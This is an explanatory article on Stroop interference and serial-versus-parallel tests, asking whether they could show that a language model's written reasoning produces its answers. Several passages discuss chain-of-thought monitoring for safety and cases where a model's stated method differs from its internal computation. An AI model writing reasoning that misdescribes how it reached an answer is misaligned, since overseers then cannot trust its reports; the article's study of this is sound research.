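# The Stroop effect and tests of whether a language model's written reasoning produces its answers

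## The Stroop task, written reasoning and the argument that connects them

The Stroop effect is the trouble people have naming the ink colour of a word when the word names a different colour. John Ridley Stroop described it in 1935, and psychologists have since published hundreds of studies of it, many about attention. They have long argued over whether the mind processes the word and the colour at the same time or one after the other.

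Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a question that sounds similar. Many of them write out a series of steps before they answer. Researchers usually call these steps a chain of thought; a plainer name is written reasoning. The steps may be how the model reached its answer, as readers naturally assume. But the model may also have reached the answer some other way and then written steps to fit it, which is called post-hoc reasoning.

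It matters which of these is happening. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from most of the leading AI companies, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers use automated monitors to check a model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to misbehave. Other researchers rely on the text more heavily. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on written reasoning, and estimate that 21.7% of them base a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text accurately describes the computation. That figure may be much too high, because a human annotator who relabelled 100 of the papers disagreed with ten that the model had put in this group, but even half of it would be a lot of papers.

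Psychologists have studied interference between words and colours for ninety years, and their methods might help someone test a language model for post-hoc reasoning. Whether they do depends on what the Stroop task measures, how a language model computes, and what the tester wants to know.

### The task and Stroop's results

A modern experiment shows one word at a time. In a congruent trial, the word matches the ink, as when RED appears in red ink, and people say "red" without difficulty. In an incongruent trial, GREEN might appear in red ink. The right answer is still "red", but people take longer to say it and sometimes say "green". Experimenters often add a neutral trial for comparison, such as a row of Xs in coloured ink (MacLeod, *The Stroop Effect*). Stroop interference is the slowing, or the extra errors, that the conflicting word causes. Errors are easier to compare between a person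 and a machine than response times are. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares people and language models on the same cognitive tasks, reports human accuracy of 97.6% on congruent trials and 92.5% on incongruent ones.

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) used a stopwatch to time students on whole sheets of 100 items rather than on single words. The sheets used five colours (red, blue, green, brown and purple), and no word appeared in the colour it named. In one experiment, 70 students read the words aloud and ignored the ink colour, and the control sheet had the same words in black. In another, 100 students named the ink colours and ignored the words, and the control sheet had solid squares of colour. MacLeod (1991), in *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, reported a repeat of both experiments, with 50 and 40 people, that produced nearly the same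 numbers.

| Task (100 items) | Control sheet | Conflicting sheet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading words, Stroop | 41.0 s | 43.3 s | 2.3 s (6%) |
| Reading words, MacLeod | 41.2 s | 41.6 s | 0.4 s (1%) |
| Naming colours, Stroop | 63.3 s | 110.3 s | 47.0 s (74%) |
| Naming colours, MacLeod | 59.8 s | 102.3 s | 42.5 s (71%) |

A conflicting word slows colour naming by about half a second per item, while a conflicting colour barely affects reading. Stroop attributed this to training, since students have had far more practice at reading words than at naming colours, and tested the idea in a third experiment. Thirty-two students practised naming the ink colours of conflicting words for eight days, and their time for 50 items fell from 49.6 to 32.8 seconds. When they went back to reading conflicting words, the ink colours now slowed them. Their reading time had risen from 19.4 to 34.8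 seconds, though it dropped to 22.0 at the next day's test.

MacLeod points out that Stroop never used a congruent condition, although later accounts often credit Stroop with one, and that researchers only began to time individual words in the 1960s. The half second per colour is therefore an average over a list, and it includes any delay caused by neighbouring items. The word "serial" in Stroop's title means that the students named items in a series down a page, and does not refer to serial processing in the mind.

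### Serial and parallel processing

Serial processing finishes one operation before starting the next, while parallel processing runs several at the same time. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, a paper on how to tell the two apart, treats them as the simplest designs a mind could have and as direct opposites. A person who sees the word GREEN in red ink might finish reading the word before starting on the colour if they process serially, but would work on both together if they process in parallel.

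A slow response in the Stroop task does not by itself show that someone processed the word and the colour one after the other. Parallel operations can also affect one another, which psychologists call crosstalk. Someone could process the word and the colour at exactly the same time and still be slow to say "red" because they are also preparing to say "green".

### How a language model produces text

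A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token in a forward pass, which runs all the text so far through a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the layer below. The model then adds the token to the text and runs again.

A language model is therefore partly serial and partly parallel. Its layers operate in order, but within each layer many components operate side by side. In Barez and colleagues' example of 24 ÷ 3, some components may retrieve the answer as a memorised fact while others place it in the eight times table and still others work out the division, all in the same pass. The model then writes serially, one token after another.

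Written reasoning matters here because the model reads back what it has written. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, that 25 + 144 = 169, that the square root of 169 is 13, and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. Once it has written "13", every later pass can use that number from the bottom layer up. Later passes can also use the internal results of earlier ones, but those results only travel upward through the layers. Korbak and colleagues explain that in the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can return to lower layers only through the text. They compare the text to working memory and conclude that any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it at some point. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong,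 adds that the number of layers limits how many serial steps fit into one pass, whereas nobody knows in advance how much parallel work fits.

The fact that the model can use its text in these ways does not show that it did so on a given problem. The triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 appears in many textbooks, and a model could well produce "30" without any working.

### Three questions about written reasoning

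When people ask whether a model "really reasons" in its written steps, they tend to run three questions together.

*Is the computation serial?* This question is about the order of operations inside the model. In the triangle example, the model may have found the third side first and then used it in the sum, or it may have reached 30 by several routes at once. The question also applies to a model that writes no reasoning.

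A tester can check whether the written text causes the answer by changing "13" to "14" in the working, letting the model carry on, and seeing whether the perimeter comes out as 31. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large experiment of this kind on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. They planted an error in one step, cut off everything after it and had the model continue. Numerical errors led to a wrong final answer 3.9% of the time on a set of school maths problems and 64.5% of the time on harder multistep arithmetic. So how much a model depends on its written text can vary greatly between tasks.

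Written reasoning can affect a model's answer without accurately describing the computation behind it. Barez and colleagues call written reasoning "causal" if its steps measurably affect the answer, and "faithful" only if it also covers every important influence on the answer and correctly describes how they fit together. If a model used its written sum and also a memorised fact that it never mentioned, its text would be causal but not faithful. Jia and Mu likewise say that their experiment measures how tightly the text constrains the answer, and does not settle whether the text reflects what happened inside the model.

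Text can affect a model's answer without giving an accurate account of its reasoning or making its computation more serial. Barez and colleagues describe work by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, who gave models meaningless filler tokens, in effect a row of dots, in place of reasoning. With suitable training, the models solved problems that they had failed without the dots. The answers therefore depended on the dots, though a row of dots is not an account of anything. The dots also don't make the computation more serial. Every token is the same dot whatever the model has worked out so far, so it can't carry a result from the model's last layer back to its first. The extra passes can only add more work in parallel. A tester who had checked only whether the text affected the answer would have been wrong to conclude that the model was reasoning step by step on the page.

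### Three premises and a conclusion

The case for using Stroop-like tests on language models goes roughly as follows.

1. Stroop interference shows that people do not process word and colour in true parallel.
2. People's reports of their own thinking miss how they process.
3. Written reasoning stands to a model's computation as a report stands to a person's.
4. So interference tests could reveal whether a model's reasoning is serial.

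This argument is a reconstruction from published pieces that no published work seems to put together in this form. Stroop did not have to ask the students how they named colours, because he could time them whatever they believed about themselves. If a model's written reasoning is no more trustworthy than a person's account of their own mind, a test that likewise does not rely on that account would be very useful.

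Stroop's figures are consistent with people processing the word and the colour one after the other, but they don't establish it. The students took 41.0 seconds to read 100 words and 63.3 seconds to name 100 colours. If they had read each word before naming its colour, the conflicting sheet should have taken about 104 seconds, and it took 110. The sum is crude (for one thing, it counts the time for speaking twice), and parallel processing with crosstalk could produce 110 seconds just as well. MacLeod, who reviewed some 400 studies, favours theories in which people process the word and the colour in parallel. The premise can be defended if "true parallel" means "parallel without crosstalk", because interference is evidence against that kind of processing. But interference is then evidence of crosstalk and does not show that processing is serial.

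The claim about reports has better support, at least in a weak form. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but wrong explanations of their own decisions. However, reports are not all worthless just because some are wrong, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out when comparing human introspection with models' explanations.

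Barez and colleagues also come closest to stating the analogy between written reasoning and a human report, though they label parts of it speculative. They hold that the brain works in parallel and that people then tell a step-by-step story about it, and they suspect that language models do something similar. This account contradicts the argument's claim about Stroop interference, even though it is the best published source for the claims about reports and written reasoning.

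The analogy has a further problem, because "report" covers two different things. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it had combined something like a lookup table of approximate sums with separate features for calculating. The model's description came after the answer and could not have influenced it, so the comparison with a person's report fits it well. But the model wrote its working for the triangle before the answer and could read it back. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this kind of text to a person thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning. It is much less clear that a finding about the first kind of report applies to the second.

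Two published papers are related to the argument's conclusion. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning that models do without writing it down, draws on the Stroop literature, but it measures how well models reason this way, not whether they do it serially. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and language models a word-analogy task and found that interference from words with similar meanings hurt both. It also led the people to work through the problem in sequence. This links interference to serial reasoning but doesn't help the argument, because interference that makes people reason serially can hardly be a neutral test of whether they were already doing so.

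Even if an interference test worked on a model and showed that its computation was serial, the tester would have answered only the first of the questions above. They would still not know whether the text caused the answer or accurately described the computation. A model can carry out several dependent steps across its layers, write nothing about them, and write a different set of steps instead.

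## What Stroop interference shows about parallel processing

Psychologists disagree about why a conflicting word slows colour naming, but in nearly all of their theories people process the word and the colour at the same time. The theories differ mainly over the stage at which the two processes interact. In some, they stay separate until the person has to speak. In others, they affect each other much earlier, and in one model they never interact. This counts against the argument's first premise, that Stroop interference shows people do not process word and colour in true parallel.

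### The race to respond

The oldest explanation, which Dunbar and MacLeod (1984) call the horse race model in *A Horse Race of a Different Color*, starts from the fact that people read words faster than they name colours. People process the word and the colour in parallel, each towards a spoken response, but the last stage before speech can hold only one response at a time. When someone sees RED in blue ink, "red" reaches that stage first, and the person has to discard it before saying "blue". Colours don't slow reading in the same way because the colour's name arrives after the word has already passed through that stage.

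This model does contain a serial step, but it comes very late, after the person has identified both the word and the colour. Someone defending the premise could use it to argue only that people can't give two responses at once, which hardly anyone would dispute.

If the faster process interferes with the slower one, then making words harder to read should shrink the interference and eventually reverse it. Dunbar and MacLeod tested this on students in Toronto by printing words backwards, or upside down and backwards. Their first attempt barely slowed reading, because the only words were five colour names and a student could recognise each from a letter or so. In the second experiment, with 40 students, they mixed the colour words with ordinary ones. Upside-down colour words now took about 300 milliseconds (ms) longer to read than normal ones, and about 100 ms longer than naming the ink. They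 still slowed ink naming, at most slightly less than before. In the third experiment, reading took nearly 200 ms longer than ink naming, and in the fourth the students needed about a second to read a word. The interference stayed much the same throughout.

The reversal did appear in part. In the last two experiments, ink colours began to slow the reading of upside-down words. The race model requires the ordinary interference to shrink when this happens, but it did not. In the fourth experiment, the colours slowed the reading of upside-down words but not of backwards ones, even though the backwards words took longer to read. Dunbar and MacLeod say that no existing theory explained this.

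They also point out that part of the race model could be saved if reading a word aloud takes longer than the word needs to affect someone naming colours. Any of 50 words could come up in the reading task, but the ink task had only five possible answers, and a person already half prepared to give one of them might need only a glimpse of the word. That is plausible, but it means that a partly processed word can interfere, which the simple race model does not allow.

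The same experiments also rule out the simplest serial account, in which people read each word and then name its colour. Stroop's totals roughly fitted that account. In Dunbar and MacLeod's second experiment, students took 1,787 ms on average to read an ordinary word aloud when it was upside down and backwards, while other students read ordinary words the right way up in 602 ms. If people had to finish reading before they could name the ink colour, naming it should have taken about a second longer for the upside-down words. Instead, it took 669 ms for those words and 678 ms for the upright ones. A defender of serial processing could reply that people give up on a word they can't read quickly, but that would still mean they can name the ink without reading the word first.

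### Two pathways that meet

By the time MacLeod reviewed the field in 1991, several psychologists had dropped the idea of a final bottleneck. In their theories, evidence for each possible answer builds up from the word and the colour together, and the person responds when one answer has enough. The best worked-out version is a small artificial neural network that Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) describe in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*. Its units pass activation to one another along connections of different strengths. One pathway carries the ink colour and another carries the word. Both run from input units through intermediate units to the same outputs, "red" and "green".

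Suppose the network has to name the ink when GREEN appears in red. MacLeod's description of how it works comes down to five steps.

1. The input units for red ink and for the word GREEN become active together.
2. A signal for the task of colour naming raises the activity of the intermediate units in the colour pathway. These units normally rest near zero, where they respond weakly, and the signal makes them more responsive.
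3. Activation moves up both pathways at once. Training has given the word pathway stronger connections, so some activation gets through it even without help from the task signal.
4. The ink adds activation to the "red" output while the word adds it to "green".
5. The network responds when one output passes a threshold. An output's strength depends on its share of the total activation, so activity in "green" delays "red".

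The network can name colours only because of the task signal in the second step. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter on the model, people have practised reading so much more than naming colours that the word would otherwise determine the response.

A made-up example, much simpler than the real network, shows how the delay arises. An answer needs a lead of 60 points. At each step, the ink adds 6 points to the right answer, and the word adds 2 points to whichever answer it names. With a neutral stimulus, the right answer takes 10 steps. With a congruent word, both sources add to the right answer, which takes 7.5 steps. With a conflicting word, the lead grows by only 4 points per step, so the right answer takes 15 steps. The conflicting trial takes twice as long as the congruent one, even though both sources add points throughout each trial.

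The network therefore produces Stroop interference from parallel processing with crosstalk. It also reproduces several effects of practice and two other findings: words slow colour naming far more than colours slow reading, and conflict usually slows responses more than agreement speeds them. MacLeod thought the network could account for all 18 of the main findings in the review, though Cohen and colleagues had simulated only some of them. It has at least one clear fault. If the word appears before the colour, the word dominates processing and causes massive interference however long the gap. A better model could fix this without making the processing serial.

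### What an extra word does

Another long-standing explanation is that reading is automatic. Adults have read so much that they can't help reading a word, and reading it takes no attention. On a strict version of this view, nothing else on the screen should affect their reading of the word.

In *Tests of the automaticity of reading*, Kahneman and Chajczyk (1983) showed people a bar of colour with a colour word next to it, and on some trials added a neutral word elsewhere. The extra word roughly halved both the interference from a conflicting colour word and the benefit of a congruent one. Even a row of Xs had some effect. Psychologists call this Stroop dilution. Like Kahneman and Chajczyk, Lowery and McDonald (2023) take it as a sign that reading depends on where a person's attention is, and so isn't fully automatic.

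Kahneman and Chajczyk also found that colour naming slowed by about 65 ms whether there was one conflicting word or two. They suggested that people read only one of the two words on each trial. If each word is equally likely to catch a person's attention, a neutral word shown with a colour word will be read in its place on half the trials, which halves the average effect. This is probably the most clearly serial explanation in the Stroop literature, but it covers only how words compete with each other. The word that is read still affects colour naming, and the explanation doesn't settle whether people process that word and the colour at the same time or one after the other.

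MacLeod and Bors later tested whether the first word a person sees blocks the next. They showed 52 students two items in the same ink, with the second replacing the first after 100 or 200 ms. A congruent word followed by a conflicting one slowed people by 68 ms, although it should have helped them, or at least done no harm, if the first word blocked the second. The reverse order slowed them by only 30 ms. When a conflicting word was paired with a meaningless string of letters, it slowed people by about 62 ms if it came first and 96 ms if it came second. MacLeod and Bors concluded that both words affect the response, and that people continue to take in the display while they prepare to speak.

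The results rule out the possibility that the first word always blocks the second, but they don't show that anyone processed both words on the same trial. Suppose a student attended only to the first word on 40% of trials and only to the second on the other 60%. Each word would have an effect on average, even though the student never read both on the same trial. This is a small example of mimicry, in which a serial and a parallel model predict the same data.

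### The fonts and the inks

The size of the Stroop effect also depends on details of the display that have little to do with how the mind is organised. Algom and Chajut (2019), in *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception*, argue that two of these details account for much of the effect.

One influence on the size of the Stroop effect is how easily people can tell the words apart compared with the colours. In most experiments the words are easier. Stroop's students took 22 seconds longer to name 100 plain colours than to read 100 black words, though neither task involved any conflict. Algom and Chajut report an analysis of 35 published results in which a bigger gap went with a bigger Stroop effect. The correlation was 0.78, so the gap accounts statistically for about 61% of the variation between results. In other experiments, researchers matched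 the words and colours for difficulty and the effect disappeared. When they made the colours easier than the words, it reversed. The changes were slight, and people could still read every word without trouble. *The loci of Stroop effects* (Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, 2021), a review of where in processing the conflict arises, mentions one experiment that removed and even reversed the effect by printing the words smaller.

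The other detail is how well the word predicts the colour. A common design combines four words with four colours, which gives four congruent pairs and twelve conflicting ones. To balance congruent and conflicting trials, experimenters show each congruent pair more often, for instance nine times against three. The word RED then appears 18 times, nine of them in red ink. Someone who has seen the word can guess the ink correctly half the time, compared with a quarter by chance, so looking at the word helps. Across the same 35 results, the strength of this link between words and colours had a correlation of 0.69 with the Stroop effect, which accounts for about 48% of the variation. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so the variation explained by the two details must overlap, and neither figure shows what one detail explains on its own. The studies compared also differed in other ways,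 so experiments that changed the display directly are better evidence.

Those experiments make it hard to interpret the Stroop effect as a measure of serial processing. If it were one, shrinking the font would switch people from serial to parallel processing. It's much more likely that people process the display the same way, but the word in smaller type has less influence. By the same reasoning, the absence of a Stroop effect doesn't show that people process word and colour independently.

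Discriminability probably doesn't fully explain the interference, however. People took longer to read Dunbar and MacLeod's upside-down words than to name the ink colours, so the words were harder by Algom and Chajut's measure. The ordinary interference should then have shrunk or reversed, but it hardly changed. Reading speed may be a poor measure here, for the reason Dunbar and MacLeod gave, but that objection would also weaken the correlation of 0.78, which depends on the same measure.

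Algom and Chajut mainly argue against conflict monitoring, the theory that the brain detects the conflict on a trial like the word GREEN shown in red and then focuses attention more tightly on the colour. Its defenders cite evidence that the Stroop effect is smaller when most trials conflict, and that people respond faster to a conflicting trial when the previous one also conflicted. Algom and Chajut attribute these findings to people learning which words tend to go with which answers, and to people responding faster when a stimulus repeats. The dispute is about how people adjust to conflict, and either side could be right whether or not people process the word and the colour in parallel.

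### Conflicting meanings and conflicting responses

If there is crosstalk, it could begin at different points. The word GREEN might interfere only because the person is about to say "green". Or the idea of green might interfere with the idea of red before the person starts to choose a response.

An experimenter can try to separate slowing caused by conflicting meanings from slowing caused by the choice of key by giving two colours the same answer. In *Distributional analyses reveal the polymorphic nature of the Stroop interference effect*, Martinon, Ferrand and colleagues (2024) had French students press one key for blue or red ink and another for green or yellow. When BLUE appears in green ink, the word and the ink correspond to different keys, but when it appears in red ink, they correspond to the same key. Any slowing in the second case, compared with a baseline of words unrelated to colour,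 must therefore come from the meanings and not from the choice of key.

Earlier studies had disagreed about whether same-key conflicts slow people compared with neutral words. Martinon and colleagues sorted each student's responses from fastest to slowest and divided them into five groups, rather than averaging them all. Same-key conflicts caused no delay among the fast responses, but they did among the slow ones in three of the four experiments. The first experiment alone had 169 students, so the pattern is unlikely to be a fluke, but Martinon and colleagues say that nobody has yet explained why conflicts of meaning affect only slow responses. Perhaps the two meanings need time to affect each other. People might also read the word more fully on slower trials, which would be compatible with serial processing too.

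Before this experiment, Parris and colleagues concluded that existing methods could not measure conflicts of meaning separately from conflicts of response. They thought the evidence was much better for a third kind, task conflict. Anything that looks like a word prompts people to read, and reading competes with naming colours. This is why TABLE, which doesn't name a colour, slows colour naming more than a row of Xs does. No baseline is therefore entirely neutral, and an experimenter who compares GREEN in red with TABLE in red will find less interference than one who compares it with XXXXX in red.

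### A race without crosstalk

In all of these theories, the word and the colour affect each other at some point, if only when the person speaks. Algom and Chajut point to a 2012 model by the psychologist Eidels in which the word and the colour never affect each other. Like the oldest theory, it describes a race between the two, but neither has to wait for the other when the person responds. The model still produces faster responses on congruent trials than on incongruent ones.

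The model assumes a task with two words and two colours. On every trial, four counters start at once, one for each word and one for each colour, including the word and colour that are not on the screen. Each counter gathers evidence at its own rate until it reaches its own threshold, and the counters for the word and colour on the screen usually run faster. The counters do not affect one another, and the first to finish determines the answer.

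Number the counters 1 for the word shown, 2 for the ink shown, 3 for the other word and 4 for the other colour. Let S(t) be the chance that a counter has not finished by time t. Because the counters are independent, the chance that none of them has finished is the product of the separate chances:

S(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × S₃(t) × S₄(t)

Suppose there are just two counters, and after 500 ms the ink counter has a 50% chance of still running and the word counter an 80% chance. The chance that both are still running is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The person therefore has a 60% chance of having an answer by then, compared with 50% from the ink counter alone. Two counters produce an answer faster on average than one, even when neither helps the other, because the person can answer as soon as either finishes.

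A congruent trial, such as RED in red ink, has two good routes to the right answer, since a win for either the word or the ink produces "red". With GREEN in red ink, a win for the word shown produces an error. The right answer has to come from the ink or, less often, from the counter for the absent word RED. If f(t) is the probability density of a counter finishing at exactly time t, the chances of a correct answer at that moment are:

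- Congruent: f₁S₂S₃S₄ + f₂S₁S₃S₄
- Incongruent: f₂S₁S₃S₄ + f₃S₁S₂S₄

Dividing each expression by the overall chance of a correct answer gives the distribution of correct response times.

The two expressions use the same four counters running at the same rates, so the race takes just as long on incongruent trials as on congruent ones. The trials differ only in which wins count as correct. Suppose that in 100 trials of each kind, the word wins five times, after 400 ms on average, and the ink colour wins 95 times, after 600 ms on average. On congruent trials, all 100 answers are correct and their average time is 590 ms. On incongruent trials, the five word wins are errors, which experimenters leave out when they average response times, so the average is 600 ms. This gives a Stroop effect of 10 ms even though the word never slowed the processing of the ink colour.

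Eidels fitted the model to an earlier experiment in which 22 people pressed one key for red ink and another for green. He excluded one person, who made errors on 31% of trials. The other 21 were on average 32.9 ms faster on congruent trials than on incongruent ones, and 20 of them were individually faster on congruent trials. Their error rate was also 1.2 percentage points higher on incongruent trials, as the model predicts. The model had ten adjustable numbers, and when Eidels let them vary freely, the counter for the ink color on the screen was the fastest, which makes sense for people trying to identify the ink color.

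However, the model can produce a Stroop effect only if people make errors, because the whole effect comes from fast wins by the word. Five of the 21 people made no errors on at least one kind of trial, and Eidels could not fit the model to their individual data. People who made more errors tended to show a bigger Stroop effect, but this tendency was weak and statistically uncertain.

A bigger difficulty is that errors are too rare to explain the effect. In the simplified example, the effect is the share of trials that the word wins multiplied by how much earlier it finishes on those trials, so winning 5% of trials by 200 ms gives an effect of 10 ms. If the word won on only 1.2% of trials, it would have to finish about 2.7 seconds before the ink to produce an effect of 32.9 ms, but people name ink colours in well under a second. The two counters for things not on the screen can add to the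 effect, but not enough. Eidels's fitted model made errors on 2.6% of trials and produced a smaller Stroop effect than the real one. Eidels also tried 200,880 combinations of settings in a second version of the model. About 96,000 produced a Stroop effect, but only 3,635 of those also got more than 90% of answers right on both kinds of trials.

The model also has no separate mechanism for interference measured against a neutral baseline. Its equations explain why congruent trials are faster than incongruent ones, whereas Stroop compared conflicting words with plain squares of colour. Eidels suggests that a conflicting word gives people more to process than a neutral stimulus does, which strains their capacity. That may be true, but it adds a shared limit that the equations leave out, which is one way the word could slow the processing of the colour after all. MacLeod's review adds to the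 problem by reporting that agreement between word and colour nearly always helps people much less than conflict hurts them. Algom and Chajut disagree, and cite studies in which most or all of the effect came from agreement.

Eidels's model is therefore unlikely to fully explain Stroop interference, and Eidels offers it only as proof that such an explanation is possible. The proof succeeds, so the difference between congruent and incongruent trials, which researchers often report as the Stroop effect, does not by itself show crosstalk.

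### Two meanings of "not truly parallel"

If "not truly parallel" means that people process the word and the colour one after the other, Stroop interference can't establish it, because Cohen and colleagues' network shows interference with both pathways active throughout. The experiments with upside-down words count against only the simplest serial account. People might still switch quickly between the word and the colour, or read the word on some trials and ignore it on others, but evidence for either would have to come from something other than the interference.

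Interference is better evidence for the weaker meaning, parallel processing with crosstalk, especially when people respond more slowly to a conflicting word than to a neutral stimulus. This isn't proof, because a serial process could produce the same slowing and the result depends on the choice of neutral stimulus.

Interference by itself shows that people process the word, at least on some trials, when they are trying to ignore it. The argument needs more evidence than that, because its conclusion is about whether reasoning is serial. Measuring the slowing is not enough to find out whether someone processed the word and the colour together or in turn. An experimenter could, for example, also vary the difficulty of processing the word and the colour independently and compare the full distributions of response times.

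## Tests that can tell serial from parallel processing

Long before psychologists thought of varying two processes independently, they tested for serial processing by giving people more items to deal with and measuring how much longer they took. If every extra item adds the same amount of time, people may be handling the items one by one, but a parallel process can produce exactly the same response times. Better tests exist, but they depend on assumptions that can fail.

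### Sternberg's straight line

The best-known use of the obvious test is in Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966). People memorised a short list of symbols and then judged whether a test symbol was on it. Their average response time rose in a straight line with the length of the list. *Lab 4. Searching Short-Term Memory*, a chapter in a university lab manual, gives the line as 400 ms plus 38 ms per symbol, or about 438 ms for a list of one and 590 ms for a list of five. Sternberg concluded, and the lab manual still teaches, that people compare the test symbol with the memorised ones one at a time, at 25 to 30 symbols per second.

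Sternberg did have an argument against parallel processing. Suppose people compare the test symbol with the whole list at once, and each comparison runs as fast as it would alone. Response time would still grow with the length of the list, because comparison times vary and a person has to wait for the slowest one to be sure that a symbol is absent. If each comparison takes 100 ms on average and the times follow an exponential distribution, the average wait is 100 ms for one symbol, 150 for two, 183 for three and 208 for four. Each extra symbol adds less time than the one before, whereas the response times Sternberg measured rose in a straight line.

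Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, points out that a straight rising line rules out only parallel processes with unlimited capacity, in which extra items don't slow down the others. In a parallel process with limited capacity, each item slows down as more are added. Townsend and several others showed in the early 1970s that such processes can also produce a straight line. A rising line mainly shows that capacity is limited, for whatever reason. A flat line is stronger evidence for parallel processing, since a serial process would have to speed up on each item by just enough to cancel out the extra ones.

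Townsend complains that many psychologists went on treating a straight line as a sign of serial processing anyway, some because they found the serial explanation simpler. It isn't obviously simpler when the effects of practice are included. With practice, response times in some tasks come to depend much less on the number of items. A parallel process that gains capacity would explain this, while a serial explanation requires that people switched to a different kind of processing.

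### Two systems with the same finishing times

An example with two items shows how complete the mimicry can be. A serial system processes the items one at a time, taking an average of 100 ms for each. A parallel system starts both at once but processes each at half speed, so each would take an average of 200 ms if the speed stayed the same. When one item finishes, the system processes the other at full speed.

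Assume again that the times follow an exponential distribution. This means that an item which is still running is always equally likely to finish in the next millisecond, however long it has been running. In the serial system, the chance that no item has finished by time t (in milliseconds) is e^(−t/100). In the parallel system, each item has a chance of e^(−t/200) of still running, and the chance that both are still running is

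e^(−t/200) × e^(−t/200) = e^(−t/100).

The two systems therefore take equally long to finish an item. After 100 ms, for instance, each item in the parallel system has a 61% chance of being unfinished, so the chance that both are unfinished is 37% (61% of 61%). The serial system has the same 37% chance of still being on its first item.

The rest is easier. The serial system starts its other item, which takes another 100 ms on average. The parallel system's remaining item has been running for a while, but with an exponential distribution this gives it no head start. It now has full speed, so it also takes another 100 ms on average. In both systems, the chance that everything has finished by time t is

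1 − (1 + t/100) × e^(−t/100),

which comes to 59% at 200 ms. No amount of data on finishing times could tell the two systems apart. It wouldn't help to know which item finished first either, as long as the serial system is equally likely to start with either one.

The same method works for longer lists. If a parallel system divides a fixed total speed equally among the items still being processed, the average time between finishes stays the same. If that average is 38 ms, the system reproduces Sternberg's line.

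Serial and parallel systems can produce the same response times even without an exponential distribution. Suppose each item always takes 100 ms at full speed. The serial system finishes one item at 100 ms and the other at 200 ms, while the parallel system, working on both at half speed, finishes both at 200 ms. An experimenter could tell the systems apart by seeing when each item finishes, but not from a response made only after both are done. As Townsend stresses, the two systems still work differently inside, since in the serial system one item waits while the other is processed.

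### Slowing each process separately

An experimenter can get further by keeping the number of items fixed and making each one harder separately. Call the two processes A and B. The experimenter measures average response times with neither slowed, with only A slowed, with only B slowed and with both slowed, and then computes

(both slowed − only B slowed) − (only A slowed − neither slowed).

This contrast compares how much slowing A delays the response when B is slow with how much it does when B is normal. The table below assumes that each process averages 100 ms normally and 200 ms when slowed, that the times are exponentially distributed, and that the parallel processes are independent and have unlimited capacity.

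| Average response time (ms, rounded) | Serial, both must finish | Parallel, both must finish | Parallel, first to finish decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slowed | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Only A slowed | 300 | 233 | 67 |
| Only B slowed | 300 | 233 | 67 |
| Both slowed | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Contrast | 0 | −17 | +17 |

In the serial system, the delays add up, so slowing A adds 100 ms to the response time whether or not B is slow. When parallel processes must both finish, slowing A adds less time if B is already slow, because the person would often have been waiting for B anyway. When the first process to finish decides the response, a normal B usually finishes before a slow A, so slowing A adds only 17 ms. If B is slow too, slowing A adds 33 ms, because neither process is then fast.

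Sternberg introduced an earlier form of this method in 1969, but it could provide evidence only for serial processing. Experimenters were supposed to interpret a nonzero contrast as a sign that both changes had affected the same stage. Townsend and other mathematical psychologists later proved that independent parallel processes give a negative contrast when all must finish and a positive one when only one must finish. These results don't depend on the exponential distribution or the particular numbers in the table.

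### The contrast at each moment

Averages throw away much of what response times contain. The experimenter can instead compute the contrast at each moment, using the chance S(t) that a person has not yet responded by time t:

[S(t) with both slowed − S(t) with only B slowed] − [S(t) with only A slowed − S(t) with neither slowed].

Psychologists call this the survivor interaction contrast. For independent parallel processes in which the first to finish decides, S(t) is the chance that A is still running multiplied by the chance that B is. The contrast then reduces to

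(how much slowing A raises A's chance of still running) × (how much slowing B raises B's chance).

Both factors are positive, so the contrast is positive at every moment when both changes have an effect. If both processes must finish, the contrast is the same product with a minus sign, so it is always negative. The area under S(t) is the average response time, so the averages in the table have the same signs.

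If processing is serial and both items must finish, the contrast starts negative and turns positive. With the numbers in the table, it is about −6 percentage points at 200 ms and +2 at 600 ms. The negative and positive areas cancel exactly, so the contrast between averages is zero. If a serial system stops after one item, and its choice of where to start doesn't depend on which was slowed, the contrast is zero at every moment.

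The curve can also identify a fifth arrangement, called coactive processing, in which parallel processes pool their evidence before the person decides. It gives a positive contrast between averages, as a race does, but its curve first dips below zero. *Systems Factorial Technology Explained to Humans* (Harding, Goulet and colleagues, 2016), a tutorial on these methods, lists five architectures that they can distinguish.

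When psychologists applied the method to Sternberg's kind of task, the results differed from person to person. Five people in Belgrade memorised two nonsense words at a time and decided whether a third matched either of them. The experimenters slowed one of the two comparisons by making the memorised word sound like the test word. On trials without a match, which force people to check both words, one person's results looked serial throughout and another's looked parallel throughout. The other three looked serial when the test word came 0.7 seconds after the list and parallel when it came after 2 seconds. The effect of the delay may not replicate, since only five people took part. But if the experimenters had averaged the five people's results, the contrast would have been close to zero and everyone would have looked serial.

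### Two targets and the capacity coefficient

Other tests give people two signals when one would be enough. *Redundant-target processing is robust against changes to task load* (2018) uses the example of a driver approaching a railway crossing, who will probably brake sooner for a flashing light and a bell together than for either alone. An independent race of the kind Eidels proposed is enough to explain the faster response.

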